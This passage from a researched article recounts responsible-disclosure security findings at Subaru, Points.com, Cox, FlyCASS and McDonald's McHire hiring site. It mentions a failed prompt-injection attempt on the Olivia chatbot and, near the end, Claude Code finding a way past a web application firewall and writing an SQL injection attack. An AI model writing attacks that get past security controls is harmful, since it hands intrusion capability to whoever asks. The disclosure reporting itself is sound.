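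The panel then asked for a second proof of identity, but the request was only a box that the browser displayed over the page. When they removed it, the buttons beneath worked and the server returned real data. As with Kia's dealer accounts, the server lacked a check, in this case authentication. Subaru's app for owners had been secure, but the employees' panel controlled the same cars.

Curry typed in his mother's surname and postcode, and her car appeared. A page called "Last Known Location" listed where the car had been each time she started the engine or used a remote command over the past year, accurate to within five metres. He exported about 1,600 positions. He hadn't realised that Subaru collected this data, though the family had apparently agreed to it when they enrolled in STARLINK.

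The panel also held customers' home addresses, emergency contacts, the last four digits of their payment cards, their cars' PINs and records of their support calls. It covered customers in the United States, Canada and Japan. An employee could search by surname and postcode, phone number, email address or VIN, and could give another person access to a car. To check that nothing would block a full takeover, Curry and Shah asked a friend if they could try it on her car. She sent them her licence plate number. They added themselves as users and unlocked the car a few minutes later, and she received no notification.

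They reported the flaw shortly before midnight on 20 November, and Subaru had fixed it by four the next afternoon. In his article, published on 23 January 2025, Curry writes that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously, but he gives no evidence for this. As of February 2026, the article was the latest about cars in his site's feed.

### The access that remained

The fix kept outsiders out of the panel, but Dealership Guy's *Security researchers uncover Subaru's location tracking habits* (2025) reports that Subaru's employees could still see drivers' location data. Curry thought this employee access was the part worth writing about, since his readers already knew how password resets go wrong. In the car industry, he wrote, an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing information of a car in California without raising any alarms, because such searches are part of the job. He doubted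 that a company could really secure a system that gives so many people such broad access.

Subaru told WIRED that the data allowed it to share a vehicle's location with the authorities in an emergency. That is a good reason to let some employees see where a car is now, but not where it has been for the past year, since an ambulance only needs the latest position. Robert Herrell, executive director of the Consumer Federation of California, objected that employees seemed to have "a scary amount of detailed information" about people who didn't know that anyone was tracking them. Carscoops, which relayed his remarks, thought the problem was probably industry-wide. It saw no clear solution for drivers except to opt out of data collection when they buy the car, and lose some of its features.

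## How did this work reach AI applications, and what did McHire expose?

SiriusXM and Spireon each served many companies, so one flaw at either exposed many cars. Several of Curry's other findings from 2023 to 2025, including one at the AI hiring site McHire, followed the same pattern outside the car industry.

### Suppliers with many customers

In 2023, Curry, Ian Carroll and Shubham Shah tested Points.com, which runs much of the technology behind airline and hotel reward schemes. Curry writes that the flaws they found between March and May would have given an attacker customers' names, billing addresses, partly hidden card details and transaction records. The website for managing all the schemes identified logged-in users by a digitally signed cookie. The signing key was the word "secret", so an attacker could have guessed it and forged an administrator's cookie.

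The modem research began after someone hacked Curry's home modem. While he was testing an unrelated flaw, an unknown computer repeated a web request he had just sent, so somebody was evidently reading his traffic. In 2024 he examined the systems of Cox, his internet provider, and found an API that sometimes accepted an unauthorised request if he sent it repeatedly. An attacker could have used it to look up business customers and change the settings on millions of modems. Cox fixed the flaw within a day and found no sign of abuse. The API had gone live only after Curry's modem was hacked, so it didn't explain the hack.

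Later in 2024, Carroll and Curry disclosed a flaw in FlyCASS, a website that small American airlines used to tell airport security who their crew members were. Recognised crew can skip passenger screening, and pilots can ride in another airline's cockpit. The login page had an SQL injection flaw, like Spireon's, and the pair used it to add an invented employee to one airline's list. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, disputed the danger, saying that it didn't rely on this database alone and that it vetted new members before issuing the barcode they show at a checkpoint. Carroll and Curry replied that officers could also type in an employee number by hand, without a barcode. They never tried to pass a checkpoint, so they didn't show that an impostor could have reached a plane.

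Curry and Shah found the ClubWPT Gold flaw in June 2025. It gave full access to the system staff used for all of the poker site's administration.

### Applying for a job with Olivia

That same month, Carroll and Curry looked at McHire. Paradox.ai built the site around a chatbot called Olivia, which asks applicants for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. Paradox says Olivia cut the time between applying and having an interview scheduled from three days to three minutes. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the site, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, Carroll's account of the case on ian.sh.

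Complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers had drawn their attention. Carroll told Wired, which broke the story on 9 July 2025, that he also found this way of hiring unusually dystopian. Carroll's article credits both men and uses "we" throughout, so it is best to treat the two flaws as joint findings.

They started by applying for a job at their local McDonald's. In the personality test, they had to mark phrases such as "enjoys overtime" as "Me" or "Not Me", and they could easily guess which answers an employer would like. The application then stopped, apparently to wait for a human.

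While they waited, they tried prompt injection on Olivia, writing messages intended to make a language model ignore its instructions. It didn't work. Olivia seemed limited to a list of prepared responses. The applicants' side of the site had no API worth investigating, so they turned to the side that restaurants use.

### A test restaurant and a number

McHire's login page for restaurants directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on, which lets them use one company login for many applications. The page also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". Carroll and Curry followed it and logged in with 123456 as both username and password. The site didn't ask for a second proof of identity, as heise online's *Data leak at McDonald's and the AI company Paradox commissioned for recruitment* points out.

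They had become the administrator of a test restaurant, whose listed employees all worked for Paradox. They could now see how McHire worked for a manager, but they hadn't reached any real applicant's data.

They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs, then opened their own conversation from the restaurant's side, where a manager could follow applicants' chats with Olivia and step in at certain stages. The page fetched the applicant's details from an API by record number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they received the contact details of someone who had applied to a real McDonald's. The server had checked that they were logged in, but not that this person had applied to their restaurant. This was an IDOR, like the one in Apple's accessory portal.

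According to ian.sh, the API returned an applicant's name, email address, phone number and address, along with each stage of the application and everything the person had entered. It also returned a token that let anyone holding it log in to the applicants' side of the site as that person and read their full chat with Olivia. Curry told Wired that the risk of phishing would have been massive, because these people were waiting for an email about a job. Someone posing as a McDonald's recruiter could have asked them for bank details and seemed quite credible.

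The IDOR was a more serious flaw than the password, which attracted most of the attention. The password alone opened a restaurant with no real applicants. The IDOR would have worked for anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox, so a manager at one restaurant could have read applications to all the others. *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that single sign-on would have limited access to real McDonald's staff. Single sign-on would have stopped Carroll and Curry but left the records open to many people who had no reason to see them.

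### The report and the repair

The search took a few hours. Carroll and Curry then couldn't find a public contact for security reports at either company, so they emailed people more or less at random. On its security page, Paradox told visitors only that they didn't have to worry about security.

They reported the flaws to both companies at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2025. McDonald's answered 38 minutes later and asked for technical details. The password stopped working an hour and 45 minutes after the report. The next evening, the researchers asked about the repair, and about half an hour later Paradox confirmed that it had fixed both flaws.

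That confirmation came 28 and a half hours after the report, while Paradox said it had fixed everything "within a few hours" and McDonald's said the fix came the same day. These accounts could all be right, since Paradox may have finished the repair well before anyone asked about it. Either way, the repair was fast compared with Kia's, which took about two months.

### What the 64 million counts

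The figure of 64 million comes from the number on the researchers' test application. If McHire numbered its records consecutively from 1, it had created about 64.2 million by the end of June 2025. Carroll and Curry tried only a few numbers, so they didn't confirm that all the others led to a record.

It is also unclear what each number stood for. Carroll's article refers to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. SecurityWeek called them applications in its headline, *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*, which it changed after publication because nobody had leaked the data online. Paradox wrote in its blog post *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were "chat interactions (NOT job applications)", and that most weren't tied to a candidate and held no personal information.

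The figure of 64 million almost certainly overstates how many people were affected, though Paradox has an interest in a low number. One person can apply to several restaurants, or apply again a year later. Someone who opened a chat with Olivia and left after one message presumably got an applicant number too. Sixty-four million is also about a quarter of the adult population of the United States, which would be a lot of applicants even for a company as large as McDonald's.

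The records that the researchers opened can't settle the question. Paradox counted seven, of which five held the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of applicants in the United States, and two held no personal information. If half of all the records held personal data, a random sample of seven would still include at least five such records 23% of the time, so the sample is compatible with what Paradox said. The sample probably wasn't random, since the researchers had started from their own record's number and worked down.

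The flaw exposed roughly 64 million chat records, an unknown share of which identified someone. Even if only one in ten held personal data, that would be more than six million records.

### How Paradox and McDonald's replied

Paradox quickly took responsibility. AI Magazine (2025) quotes its chief legal officer, Stephanie King, as saying "We own this." The company explained that it had not updated the test account's old password when it tightened its password rules. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and Paradox admitted that it should have shut the account down. None of its penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its flaws, had found the IDOR. Paradox thanked the researchers and promised a bug bounty programme and an easy way to report flaws.

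Paradox also said that only the two researchers had viewed candidates' information. Its evidence was that, according to its records, no other outsider had used the test account. But the IDOR worked from other McHire accounts too. To rule out earlier misuse, Paradox would have had to check whether any of those accounts had been used to request other restaurants' records, and *Responsible Security Update* doesn't mention such a check. It does say that Social Security numbers remained protected.

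McDonald's blamed its supplier, Paradox. It said it was "disappointed by this unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" and had ordered Paradox to fix the problem as soon as McDonald's learned of it.

Specialists interviewed by Communications of the ACM divided the responsibility differently. Adam Pilton of Heimdal Security said that a company and its supplier are typically both responsible for default passwords, and that each often assumes the other will handle them. Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps thought McDonald's should have demanded proof, before the site opened, that no such passwords remained, but he blamed Paradox for the actual failure because the account was outside McDonald's sign-on system. Temi Adebambo of Microsoft Gaming described how consultants leave default passwords in place for the customer to change after the handover. This is common, but it doesn't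 fit McHire well, because Paradox ran the site and the test account was its own.

Smales seems right about the password, because McDonald's had little chance of noticing a dormant account that belonged to another company's staff. But McDonald's could have found the IDOR by hiring someone to log in as a restaurant manager and change a number.

Later in 2025, the magazine also reported that Paradox had not announced or begun any of the security measures it had promised. This was slightly unfair, since the company's blog post had included an email address for security reports.

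### Passwords at Paradox

Eight days after Wired's report, Krebs on Security (2025), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, gave reasons to think Paradox's password problems extended beyond McHire, which the company had presented as an isolated case affecting one client. In late June, malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam. Most were weak, and many were the same password with slightly different endings. The developer had at one point used a single seven-digit password for Paradox accounts serving Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. Similar malware had infected the computer of another Paradox employee in Vietnam in late 2024.

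Paradox confirmed the theft but said few of the passwords still worked. It said most were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of an old password manager there. It added that it had required single sign-on with two-factor authentication since 2020.

Krebs found that the stolen data included the developer's login for that system. The password ended in 202506, which may stand for June 2025, so it was probably current. The malware also took a login cookie that wasn't due to expire until December. A thief can sometimes use such a cookie to skip both the password and the second proof, although a server can be set to reject it before it expires. Someone had recently offered remote access to the infected device for sale. Krebs's findings are evidence of poor password habits at Paradox, but he doesn't report that anyone used the stolen logins to reach another client's data,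 so they aren't evidence of a second exposure like McHire's.

Krebs also asked how a company with a 123456 account had passed security audits. In February 2019, Paradox had announced that it met ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security standards. The company told Krebs that its contractors hadn't been held to its internal standards at the time, and that this had since changed. Ermis Catevatis of Hiring Branch, a specialist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, listed both standards among those that describe the controls McHire lacked, such as regular checks for unused accounts with wide powers. The first audit may have taken place before the test account existed, but that wouldn't explain why Paradox's annual penetration tests also missed the account over the following six years.

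Despite the affair, Workday, which makes staff-management and payroll software, announced in August 2025 that it would acquire Paradox. It completed the purchase in October.

### An ordinary flaw behind a chatbot

The McHire exposure came from a flaw in an API, not from the language model, though news reports often described it as an AI security failure. If an applicant had manipulated Olivia into revealing another applicant's phone number, the model, or the limits placed on it, would have failed. Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate Olivia without success. They then obtained the data through the API, which would have had the same flaw if applicants had filled in a form instead of chatting with Olivia.

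Paradox could fix the IDOR by making the server check, for each request, whether the user's restaurant had received that application. Retraining Olivia or rewriting its instructions would not have fixed it, because the request never passed through the chatbot. For the same reason, Olivia's resistance to prompt injection did not protect the applicants.

The chatbot did affect what data could be exposed. A form collects answers to fixed questions, usually when the applicant submits it, whereas a chat can collect whatever people type from the first message, even if they never finish applying. This is presumably why McHire had so many records that Paradox didn't count as applications. McHire also stored them all behind one API, so a single missing check exposed all of them.

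rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe a later case in which a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum, combined with a misconfigured sign-on system, let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into the company's internal code. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after their report, and the attack, like the one on McHire, didn't depend on tricking a model.

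### What Curry has said about AI

Curry appears to have published nothing substantial about AI products or hacking with AI. No post title on his site up to February 2026 mentions either. He discussed AI's impact on security as a guest on a podcast by the cloud security company Wiz, but the episode's description in Wiz's *CROC Talks* doesn't include his opinions. In April 2024 he spoke for nearly two and a half hours on Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast, co-hosted by Justin Gardner, his partner in the Starbucks finding. The chapters of that episode, *Motivation and Methodology with Sam Curry (Zlz)* (2024), cover the limits of ethical hacking, how he chooses companies and how he takes notes, but none is about AI.

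Snyk's *What AI Means for Cybersecurity with Sam Curry* is an interview with his namesake at Zscaler.

Carroll has been more open about using AI in his own work. His article *Backstage access* (ian.sh, 2026) describes a flaw at Front Gate Tickets, which sells tickets for many large American music festivals. He suspected an SQL injection in April 2026, but a web application firewall blocked all his attempts, and he almost gave up before trying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It quickly found a way past the firewall and wrote the whole attack, which Carroll used to become an administrator with access to every festival on the platform. He did very little beyond getting it started, and found this "quite refreshing" compared with doing such work by hand ten years earlier. The article doesn't credit Curry with any part in the ticketing work, so it doesn't show whether he uses such tools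 himself.
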